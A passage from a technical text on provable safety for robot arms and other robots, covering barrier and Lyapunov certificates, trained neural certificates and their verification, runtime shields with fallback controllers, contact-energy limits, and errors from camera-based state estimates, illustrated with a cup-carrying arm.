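The constant $\gamma$ determines how early the arm has to slow down. Rearranging the inequality gives $u \le a(\gamma h/v - 1)$. With $\gamma = 10$ per second, the hand may keep its full speed until it is 20 centimetres from the person. At 12 centimetres, $h$ is 0.02 and the arm must brake at at least 4 m/s². With $\gamma = 5$, braking would begin at 30 centimetres.

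So the certificate accepts a hand that is 0.12 m away and moving at 1 m/s, because full braking would stop it with 2 centimetres to spare. Now suppose that the brakes are worn and the arm really slows at only 3 m/s². Stopping takes $1/(2 \times 3) \approx 0.17$ m, and the hand reaches the person at

$$\sqrt{1^2 - 2 \times 3 \times 0.12} \approx 0.53\ \text{m/s}.$$

The spring formula in the section on contact rules gives a force of about 110 N on a free hand, which is within its limit, and about 420 N on a hand trapped against the shelf, which is three times its limit. The proof was valid, but its model used the wrong braking rate. Checking the algebra again would not reveal the mistake, because the braking rate is an input to the proof.

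### Lyapunov functions

Aleksandr Lyapunov developed the other kind of certificate in the 1890s to study the stability of motion. For a robot that should settle in a target state $x^*$, a *Lyapunov function* $V$ satisfies

$$V(x^*) = 0, \qquad V(x) > 0 \ \text{ and } \ \dot V(x) < 0 \ \text{ for every other } x \text{ in a region } S.$$

$V$ works like the energy of a ball rolling into a bowl with friction, which keeps falling unless the ball is at rest at the bottom. If no run can leave $S$, every run that starts there converges to the target. Engineers usually take $S$ to be a set of the form $V \le c$, because a run along which $V$ falls can't leave such a set. A proof with $V$ shows that $S$ is part of the *region of attraction*, the set of all starting states from which the robot converges to the target.

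Take the hand that hovers near its target with an error $e$ and moves at a speed of $-5e$. With $V = e^2$,

$$\dot V = 2e\,\dot e = -10e^2,$$

which is negative unless the error is zero, so the hand converges from any distance at which the speed law holds.

A barrier function proves that the robot never breaks a rule such as the distance rule, a tilt limit, or a contact limit that an engineer has turned into a speed limit. A Lyapunov function proves that the hand comes to rest over the shelf, or that a walking robot regains its balance after a push. In general, neither can replace the other. An arm can satisfy a barrier function without ever placing the cup, and the hand can hit somebody on its way to the shelf even when a Lyapunov function proves it will get there, unless the set $V \le c$ contains no state in which the hand touches a person.

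### Training a network to be the certificate

Writing $h$ by hand works for a braking arm but rarely for a robot with many joints. Methods that compute the largest possible safe set on a grid become impractical above about five state variables. Many researchers therefore train a neural network to act as the certificate, and penalise it wherever it breaks one of the conditions. With $[z]_+ = \max(z, 0)$ and a small margin $\delta$, a typical loss for a barrier function is the average over sampled states of

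$$\underbrace{[\delta - h(x)]_+}_{x\ \text{safe}} \;+\; \underbrace{[h(x) + \delta]_+}_{x\ \text{unsafe}} \;+\; \underbrace{\big[-\max_u \dot h(x,u) - \gamma h(x)\big]_+}_{x\ \text{safe}}.$$

Vertovec and colleagues use a smoothed version of this. They first train the network to separate safe states from unsafe ones, then phase in the condition on $\dot h$. Training a Lyapunov function works the same way, with penalties where $V$ is not positive or does not decrease. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) makes this easier by adding the network to a quadratic function, which is already bowl-shaped.

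The term for safe states is awkward because engineers have to decide which states to label safe, and a state that is harmless now can still lead to an unavoidable collision. *How to Train Your Neural Control Barrier Function* (So, Serlin and colleagues, 2023) points out that if they label too many states as safe, no valid $h$ can fit the labels. If they label too few, the certified set is needlessly small, and without the term it can be empty.

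They avoid the labels by starting from a policy. Let $\ell(x)$ be a safety margin such as the distance to the person, and let $h_\pi(x)$ be the smallest margin the robot would ever have if a policy $\pi$ took over in state $x$:

$$h_\pi(x) = \min_{t \ge 0}\ \ell(x_t), \qquad x_0 = x.$$

This is the robustness of an "always" rule, evaluated on the run that $\pi$ would produce. As that run proceeds, past moments drop out of the minimum, so $h_\pi$ can't decrease. The action $\pi(x)$ therefore always satisfies the barrier inequality, and $h_\pi$ is a control barrier function for any choice of $\pi$. If $\pi$ is full braking, the smallest distance is $d - v^2/(2a)$, which is the function from the braking example.

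For more complex policies, which have no such formula, So and colleagues simulate the policy, record the worst margin over a stretch of each run, and train a network to predict the worse of that margin and its own estimate for the end of the stretch. The resulting *policy neural control barrier function* can then filter the actions of any other policy. They also repeat the procedure with the filtered policy as the new $\pi$, which tends to enlarge the safe set. In a simulation with two quadcopters, this left 90% fewer unsafe starting states than the next best method. It also worked on a simulated F-16 with 16 state variables and a policy that would otherwise have flown it into the ground, and on two real quadcopters that had to avoid a walking robot.

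### Why a loss near zero proves nothing

The theorem about $h_\pi$ holds for the exact function, and a trained network only approximates it. According to So and colleagues, claiming a safety guarantee for the network requires checking the inequality, which they don't do in their experiments. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to judge robot policies, lists the method as an example of a formal proof that covers all possible trajectories. That description fits the exact function but not the networks in the experiments.

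*Neural Certificates for Safe Control Policies* (2020) notes that a loss of exactly zero over all states would make the certificate valid. Training, however, only measures the loss on samples. A million samples on an even grid give about 32 values per variable for a system with four variables, but fewer than three for an arm with seven joints and 14 variables. The inequality can easily fail in a region between the samples, and a run that enters that region may leave the certified set.

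Small error rates are common even in fully trained networks. In *Neural Control Barrier Functions for Safe Navigation* (2024), the trained network wrongly gave a positive value to 0.084% of the tested states inside obstacles, or about one in 1,200. The network is therefore not a valid certificate, although an engineer cannot tell from this rate whether the robot can reach those states.

Good behaviour in simulation does not guarantee that a controller's certificate will pass verification. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) trained controllers together with Lyapunov functions for a cart that balances a pole. Without the second stage of training, all sampled runs still reached the target, but none of the Lyapunov functions passed formal verification. The controllers may well have been fine, but the Lyapunov functions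 did not prove it.

The missing second stage uses counterexamples. A search program looks for states in which $V$ does not fall, training corrects the network at those states, and the two steps repeat until the search finds no more. Manganaris and colleagues call this search *falsification*. A verifier must still check the whole region afterwards.

### The best verified results

To check a region, a verifier bounds the network's output and gradient, along with the robot's motion, and splits the region wherever the bounds are too loose, as in branch-and-bound. This is harder than an ordinary proof about a network because the inequality multiplies the gradient by the motion, and simple bounds on a product are loose unless the region is small.

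Vertovec and colleagues divide the state space into simplices, which generalize triangles to higher dimensions, and compute linear bounds on each. If the bounds don't prove or disprove the inequality, the program splits the simplex at its longest edge. Most splits occur where $h$ or the margin in the inequality is close to zero. Running on a desktop graphics card with 6 GB of memory, the program certified all six networks they tested. The easiest needed 1,432 simplices and the hardest about three million. dReal, an older general-purpose solver, finished two of the six.

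Li and colleagues extended α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the competition Ladner and colleagues describe, so that it can bound these gradients. On systems with two variables it took 3 to 4 seconds, against between 2 minutes and 11 hours for dReal. The times rise steeply with the number of variables:

| System | State variables | What was proved | Size of the verified set | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
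| Six barrier functions, Vertovec and colleagues | 2 to 4 | The certified set is invariant | Conditions hold on the whole region checked | 2 seconds to 36 minutes |
| Pendulum, path tracking and similar, Li and colleagues | 2 | Runs reach a small set around the target | Volume 58 to 2,947 | 3 to 4 seconds |
| Cart with a pole, Li and colleagues | 4 | Runs reach a small set around the target | Volume 306 | 21 hours |
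| Quadrotor in a plane, Li and colleagues | 6 | One set is invariant | The set $V \le 0.2$ | 58 hours |
| Quadrotor in space, Li and colleagues | 12 | Nothing | None | – |

Each volume is a product of metres, radians and speeds, so volumes are only comparable within one system. For the cart with a pole, the best earlier method had reached a volume of 0.93, about 330 times smaller. In four dimensions, that factor corresponds to a set roughly four times as wide in each direction. The earlier methods also solved a discrete-time version of the problem, so the comparison is less direct.

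For the six-variable quadrotor, Li and colleagues checked the inequality only in a very thin shell around the set $V \le 0.2$. This proves that no run leaves the set, but not that runs inside it converge. They report a far larger region of attraction for this system, and their evidence for it is a search that found no counterexample. For the 12-variable quadrotor, more than a million sampled runs all converged, yet longer searches often found states that broke the Lyapunov condition. By the rule of three from the first section, the runs limit the failure rate to about three in a million for starting states drawn in the same way. The runs are useful evidence about the controller, but the Lyapunov function is not valid.

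These verifiers cannot handle the whole cup arm, which has 14 variables for its joints alone. A certificate for the arm's distance and speed along a line needs only two variables and no network.

### What the proof takes for granted

Even a verified certificate holds only if the motion model is accurate, the motors can produce the actions that the proof assumes, the controller reacts at every instant, and the robot stays in the region that the verifier checked. Engineers can work around a failure of any of these conditions, but each workaround makes the robot slower, the guarantee weaker or the proof harder.

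In the braking example, the engineer can allow for error in the motion model by putting the worst plausible braking rate into $h$. If that rate is 3 m/s² instead of 5, the arm needs 17 centimetres of clearance at full speed rather than 10, even when its brakes work perfectly.

A moving person requires another term. If somebody can approach at a speed of up to $w$, then

$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2a} - \frac{wv}{a}$$

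works in the same way, because the last term covers the distance the person travels while the arm brakes. At 1 m/s for both, the arm needs 30 centimetres. The guarantee also becomes weaker. Once the arm has stopped, the person can still walk into it, so the certificate proves only that the arm is at rest when they touch.

For stability, Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, add an unknown disturbance to the model and require $V$ to fall for every disturbance up to a known limit. Suppose something pushes the hovering hand off course at up to 5 centimetres per second. Then

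$$\dot V \le -10e^2 + 0.1\,|e|,$$

which is negative only while the error exceeds 1 centimetre. The hand no longer provably converges to its target, only to within about a centimetre of it. Wei and colleagues tested the method on six simulated systems, including a type of factory arm. They report that the extra requirement makes both training and verification considerably harder. To speed up verification they use networks whose output can change only at a limited rate, which also restricts the functions those networks can represent. The limit on the disturbance is itself an assumption, and someone has to measure it on the real robot.

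A barrier function is valid only if the robot's actuators can keep it from falling below zero. Suppose the arm's speed $v$ is capped at 20 times its distance $d$ from a person per second, so $h = 20d - v$. This would be a valid barrier function if the motors could brake arbitrarily hard, but the real arm can brake at only 5 m/s². At 1 m/s and 5 centimetres from the person, $h$ is zero, so the rule allows the state. Keeping $h$ from falling would take braking of 20 m/s², so the arm hits the person at about 0.7 m/s.

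So and colleagues report that work on barrier functions often ignores such limits. They also show that for a mass with limited acceleration and no top speed, every rule of this form fails except the one that forbids approaching at all. The cup arm has a top speed, and the rule becomes valid with a factor of 5 instead of 20. It then requires a distance of 20 centimetres at full speed, twice the stopping distance. The general fix is to take the maximum in the barrier inequality only over actions the motors can deliver, as Vertovec and colleagues do. This makes a valid $h$ harder to find and usually shrinks the certified set.

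In continuous time, the barrier inequality has to hold at every instant, but the arm's checker runs only ten times a second. With $\gamma = 20$, the inequality allows full speed down to a distance of 15 centimetres. The verified braking rule in the previous section failed with the same threshold because the next decision came too late.

Stability can fail in the same way. If the hovering hand's velocity is $-25e$ instead of $-5e$, then $\dot V = -50e^2$ and the certificate looks even stronger. But if the robot holds each command for a tenth of a second, the hand moves by $-2.5e$ and the new error is $-1.5e$. The hand overshoots further with every decision until it reaches its speed limit.

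One repair is to subtract $v\Delta$, the distance the hand covers between checks, from $h$, which restores the 20 centimetres from the second section. Another is to require that $V$ be lower at the next decision than at the current one, with the command held in between. That condition would have rejected the faster controller, but a collision rule would still need a margin or an enclosure of the path between decisions.

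A verifier checks the inequality only inside a bounded region, and a run may leave that region at a point where the certificate still classifies the state as safe. Li and colleagues therefore require the robot's motion to point inwards wherever the certified set touches the region's edge. Vertovec and colleagues do not list this condition. Their model of the cart with a pole covers tilts of up to 30°, but their safety rule limits only the cart's position. Their proof therefore also needs $h$ to be negative at the 30° edge, or a separate argument that the pole never reaches it.

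The Lyapunov condition also usually fails in a small area around the target, because a trained $V$ is rarely exactly zero there. Li and colleagues leave out a small set $V \le c_1$ and prove that runs enter it and stay. That is probably good enough for a cup on a wide shelf, if the set is smaller than the available space.

Engineers can enlarge the region, but the verifier then has more to check, and the table shows how quickly the required computation grows. They can also test the inequality while the robot runs, which detects failures in the states the robot visits but doesn't prove that the inequality holds in other states.

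## Shields and the fallback they depend on

A shield based on a barrier function tests each proposed action against an inequality. Many other shields rely on a fallback instead. Before an action reaches the motors, they check whether the fallback could still keep the robot safe afterwards.

### The shield theorem

Let $f(s, a)$ be the state that follows when the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\beta(s)$ be the action the fallback would take. Call a state *recoverable* if the robot would obey the safety rule, then and for ever after, with the fallback in control from that state on. If $R$ is the set of recoverable states and the policy proposes $a$, the shield executes

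$$a^* = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } f(s,a) \in R,\\ \beta(s) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The shield theorem states that a robot that starts in a recoverable state never breaks the rule, whatever the policy proposes:

$$s_0 \in R \;\Longrightarrow\; s_t \in R \ \text{ for every } t \ge 0.$$

The proof is by induction. Suppose the robot is in a recoverable state. If the shield admits the proposed action, the next state is recoverable because the shield has checked that it is. If the shield rejects the action, the fallback acts instead. The fallback can keep the robot safe forever from the current state, so it can still do so one step later, which makes the next state recoverable too. Every recoverable state obeys the rule, so the robot never breaks it.

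Real robots are less predictable than $f$. If several next states are possible, because the brakes vary or a person may move, the shield has to check that all of them are recoverable, and the fallback has to work for every possible outcome. The proof is otherwise the same.

None of this depends on the policy. The guarantee would hold for a random number generator as well as for a network with 7 billion parameters. It depends on these premises instead:

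| Premise | For the cup arm | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Safe start | The arm is at rest and clear of the person when the shield starts | The fallback may already be too late |
| Accurate model | The brakes deliver 5 m/s², and nobody moves faster than the model allows | The shield admits an action after which the arm can't stop in time |
| Known state | The distance reading is correct, or its error has a known limit | The shield checks the wrong situation |
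| Working fallback | Braking obeys the rule from every state that the shield accepts | The shield rejects an action and the arm still hits the person |
| Full control | Every command passes through the shield before the motors act on it | An unchecked command moves the arm |

The theorem also covers only the rule the engineers wrote down. Wan and colleagues similarly say that the guarantees of rule-based checkers in general hold only if the criteria, state estimates and assumptions about motion fit the task.

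### Before or after the policy chooses

A shield can either remove unsafe actions before the policy chooses or replace an unsafe action after the policy chooses it.

Removing unsafe actions before the policy chooses is practical when there are few actions, such as braking, holding speed and accelerating. Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, do this during training, so the policy doesn't have to crash in order to learn to avoid crashes. A vision-language-action policy outputs continuous motions for several joints, and a program can't list all the safe ones. Shields for such policies therefore usually act after the policy has chosen an action, which also lets them work with a policy that is already trained.

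When a shield replaces an action during training, the reward results from the action the robot took, not the one the policy proposed. If the training software credits the proposed action, the policy may learn that its unsafe proposals work well.

### Shields computed from a finite model

If the model has a finite number of states, a program can compute the recoverable ones in advance. It starts with the set $W_0$ of all states that obey the rule. It then deletes every state in which each available action could lead out of the set, and repeats this until nothing changes:

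$$W_{k+1} = \{\, s \in W_k : \text{some action } a \text{ has } f(s,a,w) \in W_k \text{ for every } w \,\}.$$

Here $w$ stands for whatever the surroundings might do. The calculation treats the problem as a game in which $w$ is always the worst possible move for the robot.

Take the cup arm and a motionless person, with the rule that the hand stays at least 5 centimetres away. Let the hand have three possible speeds, 0, 0.5 and 1 m/s. In a tenth of a second it can keep its speed or move up or down by one level, which matches its braking rate of 5 m/s². From 1 m/s, braking for one step takes the hand 7.5 centimetres forward, and braking for another takes it 2.5 more. The smallest distance that survives each round of deletions is:

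| Speed | Rule alone | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 cm | 5 cm | 5 cm |
| 0.5 m/s | 5 cm | 7.5 cm | 7.5 cm |
| 1 m/s | 5 cm | 12.5 cm | 15 cm |

Another round deletes no more states, and the shield then stores the allowed actions for each remaining state. At 1 m/s and 20 centimetres, the shield blocks holding speed because that would bring the hand to 10 centimetres at full speed, a state the program has deleted. At 25 centimetres the hand may hold its speed, which agrees with the threshold in the second section. This shield needs no separately designed fallback, because every remaining state has at least one allowed action and any of them can serve as the fallback.

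A specification is *realizable* if the robot has some way to obey it whatever the surroundings do, which in this calculation means that the starting state is never eliminated. Many reasonable-sounding rules are not realizable. Suppose the person may walk towards the arm at 1 m/s, or 10 centimetres per step. Even a stationary arm then needs 15 centimetres of clearance after the first round, 25 after the second, 35 after the third, and so on until no states remain. Letting the arm retreat only delays this, because the arm is bolted to a bench and runs out of room.

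Engineers can make the rule realizable by weakening it or by assuming that people approach more cautiously. A common weaker rule, used in the barrier example with a moving person, requires the arm to be at rest whenever it touches someone. If the arm stops in time, it satisfies this rule wherever the person goes.

The toy model with 40 distances has 120 states. A grid over the arm's 14 joint variables would have far too many, as the section on closed-loop proofs showed. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) uses a newer kind of synthesis that works with formulas over continuous quantities instead of a list of states. Researchers have proved that this kind of synthesis can be done automatically for some classes of rules, but not for all.

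### Simulating the fallback

A shield can also test whether a state is recoverable when the robot is about to enter it. Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, does this by simulation. At each time step the shield goes through the following procedure:

1. Simulate the policy's proposed action for one step.
2. From the resulting state, simulate the fallback for up to $N$ steps.
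3. If the simulated robot reaches a known invariant set without breaking the rule on the way, execute the proposed action.
4. If it breaks the rule, or has not reached the invariant set in time, execute the fallback's action instead.

Suppose the cup arm's policy proposes holding 1 m/s at 27 centimetres from a motionless person. The simulated hand moves to 17 centimetres, brakes to 9.5 and then stops at 7, so the shield allows the action. At 22 centimetres, the same action takes the simulated hand to 12 and then 4.5 centimetres, which violates the 5-centimetre rule, so the arm brakes. The policy regains control as soon as one of its proposals passes the test, so the arm doesn't have to stop completely.

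The shield checks only the current situation, so engineers don't have to analyse every possible room in advance. The computation grows in proportion to $N$. If a check takes too long, the shield can treat it as a rejection without weakening the guarantee, as long as the fallback's action is ready.

Bastani divides the fallback into two parts. A recovery policy tries to bring the robot to a safe resting state, and an equilibrium controller keeps it there. The recovery policy can be an unverified neural network because the shield simulates it before relying on it. A poor recovery policy makes the shield reject more actions but does not make the robot less safe. The equilibrium controller needs a proof because no finite simulation can show that the robot will stay safe forever. The proof is easy for an arm that holds its position with brakes. For a robot that has to balance, Bastani uses a standard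 linear controller and computes an invariant set around the resting state.

In the experiment, a simulated cart had to move to the right while keeping a pole within 0.15 radians (about 9 degrees) of upright. The policy trained on 200-step runs and was perfectly safe in tests of that length, where the shield only made it slower. In 1,000-step runs, the policy alone was almost never in a safe state, while the shielded version remained safe throughout. A third version, whose fallback had no recovery policy, was also safe but barely moved.

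The theorem assumes that the robot's state is known exactly and that its motion follows a known equation without random disturbances. Calculating the invariant set also requires the equation to be a polynomial, which the cart's is not. Bastani uses a polynomial approximation and acknowledges that the theoretical guarantee does not hold in such cases, although the approximation is very accurate near the upright position.

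In *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2019) move most of this work offline. Their software searches for a simple program that imitates the network and that a verifier can prove safe. For a pendulum balanced upright, the program it found sets the control action to $-12.05\eta - 5.87\omega$, where $\eta$ is the angle and $\omega$ is the rate at which it changes. The proof also produces an invariant set, defined by a polynomial inequality. At runtime, the shield only evaluates this inequality at the predicted next state, and the simple program takes over if the network's action would take the system outside the set. Zhu and colleagues report that this typically adds a few percent to the running time. The shield is fast because the set is computed in advance for a particular environment, but it needs a new proof if that environment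 changes in a way the model did not include.

### Checking the model as well as the action

The shields described so far rely entirely on their model being correct. Fulton and Platzer's method, *justified speculative control*, adds a test of the model. An engineer first proves that a controller with several permitted actions is safe for a given set of motion equations. A tool called ModelPlex then uses that safety proof to derive two monitors, which are formulas the robot can evaluate as it runs, along with a proof that the monitors are correct.

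The controller monitor tests whether the proved controller would permit a proposed action in the current state. The model monitor compares the states before and after the last action and tests whether the change fits the model's equations. As long as it does, the policy may choose only from the permitted actions, and the safety proof applies to whatever the policy learns. If the change doesn't fit, the policy may choose any action.

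The worn brakes from the previous section show what the model monitor adds. Suppose the cup arm begins to brake at 1 m/s, 15 centimetres from the person. The model predicts that after a tenth of a second it will have slowed to 0.5 m/s and travelled 7.5 centimetres. With brakes that deliver only 3 m/s², it is still moving at 0.7 m/s and has travelled 8.5 centimetres. The monitor detects the mismatch at the next check, but the arm now needs about 8 centimetres to stop and has only 6.5, so it reaches the person at roughly 0.3 m/s. Engineers should therefore have the arm brake hard from time to time when nobody is near, so that the monitor can detect the fault safely. The model must also allow for some variation, because with exact equations ordinary sensor noise would constantly trigger the monitor.

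Fulton and Platzer tested the method on a simulated car that follows another. The car may close in briefly only if the remaining gap would still leave it room to slow down. Increasing the distance is always permitted, which makes the controller realizable. The basic algorithm depends on this because it assumes that the list of permitted actions is never empty.

After 100,000 training steps, the policy learned without the monitors crashed from 10,492 of 12,848 starting states. The policy learned with them never crashed, but from 12,375 states (96%) it braked too much and lost the car in front. It followed at a steady distance from the remaining 473. The policy learned without the monitors did so from 72.

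In another test, the simulator moved the cars 2 units closer together at random in 5% of steps, which the equations did not allow for. The policies learned with the monitors then crashed from between three and seven starting states. The result is good but experimental, because the theorem covers only surroundings that match the model. Permitting any action after a mismatch may suit a learning program in a simulator, but for a robot arm beside a person, braking would usually be better, even though the proof doesn't cover that either.

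### Running the shield only where it is needed

A shield that analyses every action can be slow. Corsi and colleagues measured this on two simulated navigation tasks, training more than 250 policies for each and selecting the five best. In the simpler task, Particle World, these five had no collisions in 100 test runs, but a verifier found inputs on which each behaved unsafely. In further runs the policies had collision rates of 0.2 to 0.6%, and a shield reduced them to zero. The shield changed only 5 to 11% of the actions but made the computation 31 to 40 times slower.

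Most of this checking changed nothing, so the team used an offline verifier to find out where it was unnecessary. Their program divides the policy's inputs into regions and estimates from samples which ones are safe, and the verifier then tries to prove that those regions are safe. The program treats every region not proved safe as potentially unsafe. In Particle World, there were about 60,000 of these small regions on average. The program merges them into fewer, larger ones so that the robot can quickly look up where it is. The merged regions may include some safe inputs, which makes the shield run more often than necessary. At runtime, the policy acts alone in the proved regions, and the shield checks its actions elsewhere.

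| | Particle World | Mapless Navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown with the shield always on | 31 to 40 times | 4.4 to 4.8 times |
| Share of steps on which the shield ran | 29 to 45% | 1 to 62% |
| Slowdown with the shield on only where needed | 13 to 22 times | 1.5 to 3.6 times |

The proofs took about two hours per policy in Particle World. In Mapless Navigation, where a robot finds its way with local sensors, Corsi and colleagues saved time by skipping the proofs and relying on the sampling estimate. Those results show how much time the method can save, but their guarantee is only probabilistic.

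The slowdowns look worse than they are because they are measured against a small network. If the network takes a tenth of a millisecond, a 40-fold slowdown still gives the robot a decision every 4 milliseconds. A vision-language-action policy takes much longer to produce an action, so the same shield would add relatively little delay. But no verifier can yet prove anything useful about such a policy's behaviour over large regions of its inputs, so the shield would have to run all the time.

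In each region, engineers also have to prove that the next state is recoverable. If they only rule out immediate collisions, the arm could still brake too late, as in the section on closed-loop proofs.

### SARA shield: limiting the energy of a contact

A shield that forbids all contact stops the robot whenever someone comes close. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) presents SARA shield, which allows contact if the arm is moving slowly enough not to cause injury. It distinguishes contacts that could trap a body part from those where the person can recoil.

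In each control cycle, SARA shield plans one step of the policy's intended motion, followed by a braking manoeuvre along the same path. It computes all the space that each link of the arm could occupy during this motion. It does the same for each part of the person's body, assuming that no part moves faster than 1.6 m/s and allowing for errors and delays in the measurements. For every short time interval, link and body part, one of these conditions must hold:

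- the two cannot touch;
- they can touch, but the link cannot trap the body part, and its energy is below the limit for free contact;
- the link could trap the body part, and its energy is below the limit for trapped contact.

If the whole planned motion passes, the arm executes the intended step. Otherwise it follows the braking manoeuvre from the last plan that passed. The shield has already checked that manoeuvre, so the induction from the shield theorem applies.

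The shield rules out trapping if the body part cannot reach the shelf, table or other surface behind it, if the gap between the link and the surface is wider than the body part, or if every point on the link is moving away from the surface. For the width of the body part, it uses the measurements of a person larger than 95% of the population. It has to check every point on the link, not just the nearest, because a turning link can move away from a wall at one end while the other end swings towards it. The shield applies similar tests to pairs of links that could close on a hand like scissors. If several body parts could be caught together, such as both hands between the arm and a table, it adds up their widths and uses the lowest of their energy limits.

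The energy that counts for a link is

$$T_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\dot q^\top E_i\, B(q)\, E_i\, \dot q,$$

where $q$ and $\dot q$ are the joint angles and speeds, $B(q)$ describes how the arm's mass is distributed in that posture, and $E_i$ sets the speeds of all joints beyond link $i$ to zero, because they do not move that link. The limits, in joules, depend on the body part and the shape of the tool:

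| Body part | Blunt tool, trapped or free | Edged tool, trapped | Edged tool, free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.375 |
| Lower arm | 1.3 | 0.02 | 0.375 |
| Upper arm | 1.5 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Chest | 1.6 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Face | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.11 |

With the effective mass of 8.4 kg from the section on contact rules, the cup arm could touch a hand at up to 0.34 m/s with a blunt gripper. With an edged tool, the limit is 0.30 m/s if the hand is free to recoil, but only 0.07 m/s if the hand might be trapped. The blunt limit is higher than the 0.18 m/s calculated earlier for a trapped hand because it applies to the initial impact. The arm then needs a separate reaction to release the hand quickly enough to meet the lower limit for sustained force.

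The limits also come from different kinds of evidence. Those for blunt tools come from a draft ISO standard and roughly match studies of when people begin to feel pain. Most of the limits for free contact with sharp tools come from tests for skin damage on animal dewclaws. As a result, the limits allow a wedge to hit a free hand with 2 joules, four times the limit for a blunt tool, so a contact within the limits could still hurt.

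### Speed gains and impact tests

To measure how much SARA shield slows a robot down, Thumm and colleagues recorded six people stacking blocks, driving screws and doing three other tasks within the arm's reach. They then simulated the arm's motion around these recordings and calculated how much of its planned path the arm completed with each method, compared with an arm without a shield.

| Method | Path completed | Provably safe under the paper's assumptions? |
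|---|---|---|
| Stop if anyone is within 1.17 m of the base | 7% | Yes |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 39% | No |
| Stop at the last possible moment before contact | 59% | Yes |
| Slow to 0.25 m/s if anyone is within 0.73 m | 65% | No |
| Limit speed by the arm's effective mass, assuming a still person | 80–83% | No |
| SARA shield, treating every contact as trapped | 82% | Yes |
| SARA shield | 93% | Yes |

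The calculation took 0.4 milliseconds on average, within the arm's control cycle of 6 milliseconds. In a trial on a real arm, the arm completed 94% of the path with SARA shield and 56% with the method that stops at the last moment. The simulation used recordings of people working next to a stationary robot, so the real trial is a useful check that the gain persists when people can react to the arm.

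The gain from distinguishing free from trapped contact, about 10 percentage points for both blunt and sharp tools, is harder to interpret. The published limits for blunt tools are the same for both types of contact, so those limits alone can't explain the improvement with the blunt tool.

To test trapped contact, the team drove the arm into a certified force sensor that imitates the stiffness of different body parts. They took five measurements for each of four tool shapes and five body parts, and none exceeded its limit. They entered the body part's position by hand, so the test covered speed control but not the tracking of people or the detection of trapping.

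In the free-contact tests, the arm struck a pendulum with a mass between 1.1 and 6.1 kg. The team calculated the transferred energy from the height of the swing, and it was always below the limit. This is weaker evidence, because the pendulum may well gain less energy than the arm has. Thumm and colleagues note that at higher speeds the pendulum gained much less energy than the limit, which suggests that the collisions were not fully elastic.

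The guarantee also depends on a map of every surface that could trap someone and on the person's position, which a motion-tracking system supplied in the experiments. The energy calculation assumes that people do not move into a harmful contact themselves. If someone swings a hand at 1 m/s into a robot arm that is moving slowly enough to pass the check, the impact can exceed the limit.

### When stopping is not safe

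Braking is a good fallback for an arm bolted to a bench because it is simple, engineers can test it thoroughly, and the brakes on most industrial arms engage automatically when the power fails. But braking satisfies only some safety rules. An arm that stops with someone's hand trapped against the shelf may keep pressing on it. In the force tests, Thumm and colleagues therefore used a force sensor on the arm and a separate program that responded to contact within a tenth of a second.

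Braking can also cause a different kind of accident. At 5 m/s², the surface of the coffee tilts relative to the cup by about 27 degrees, even without sloshing, so a full cup will spill. To keep the tilt below 15 degrees, the arm can brake at only

$$g \tan 15^\circ \approx 2.6\ \text{m/s}^2,$$

and it then needs 19 centimetres to stop from full speed instead of 10. If a person's hand appears 15 centimetres away, hard braking spills the coffee and gentle braking hits the hand. Each rule has a safe action, but no action satisfies both. Engineers can prevent this by making the arm slow down earlier whenever it carries a full cup. They also need to decide which rule takes priority if the situation arises anyway, because the shield has to do something.

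Stopping safely is harder for a walking robot, because cutting its power may make it fall. If a 60 kg robot's centre of mass drops by half a metre, the fall releases nearly 300 joules, while SARA shield's limit for a blunt contact with the chest is 1.6 joules. A walking robot's fallback therefore has to be a controlled motion, which needs power, working motors, a good estimate of the robot's balance and enough grip on the floor. If the robot's capture point has moved beyond its toes, it also needs somewhere to step.

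Bastani uses a running robot to illustrate how the two-part fallback could work. The shield lets the robot run only at speeds from which the recovery policy can bring it to a standstill. Bastani did not test this example, and the cart-pole system used in the experiments has only four state variables.

The gameplay filter, which Duy Nguyen, Kai-Chieh Hsu and colleagues presented in 2024, applies a similar idea to four-legged robots. Training in simulation produces a fallback and an adversary that learns to make it fail by pushing the robot and exploiting differences between simulation and reality. At runtime, the filter simulates the robot taking the proposed action and then using the fallback against the adversary. If the fallback fails, the filter rejects the action. The model has 36 state variables, three times as many as the quadrotor for which the verifier in the previous section could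 prove nothing. The team tested the filter on two kinds of physical robot, including while somebody tugged at them and while they crossed terrain that was not in the simulator.

Testing the fallback against a trained adversary in simulation scales much better than a proof, but the result is weaker. The adversary is a learned network, so it may miss the push that would topple the robot, and winning one simulated match doesn't show that the fallback would win every other. A better adversary can't remove the problem of realizability either, because a strong enough shove leaves a walking robot with no action that keeps it upright. Any guarantee therefore has to state the largest push it covers. Beyond that limit, a fallback can only make the fall less harmful, for example by directing it away from a nearby person.

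## Shields that rely on cameras and estimates

In the experiments with SARA shield, a motion-tracking system supplied the person's position. A robot in an ordinary kitchen has to estimate that position from camera images, and the estimate can easily be a few centimetres off. The shield theorem assumes a known state, so a shield that is correct for every true state can still allow a dangerous action when it relies on an estimate.

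### A safe action for the wrong state

Suppose the cup arm is moving at 1 m/s towards a motionless person 18 centimetres away. It may keep full speed only with at least 20 centimetres of clearance, so with a correct reading the shield would make it brake. But the camera puts the person at 21 centimetres. From there, the hand would be 11 centimetres away at the next check and would need 10 to stop, so the shield admits the action. In reality the hand is then only 8 centimetres away, and even with full braking it reaches the person at

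$$\sqrt{1^2 - 2 \times 5 \times 0.08} \approx 0.45\ \text{m/s}.$$

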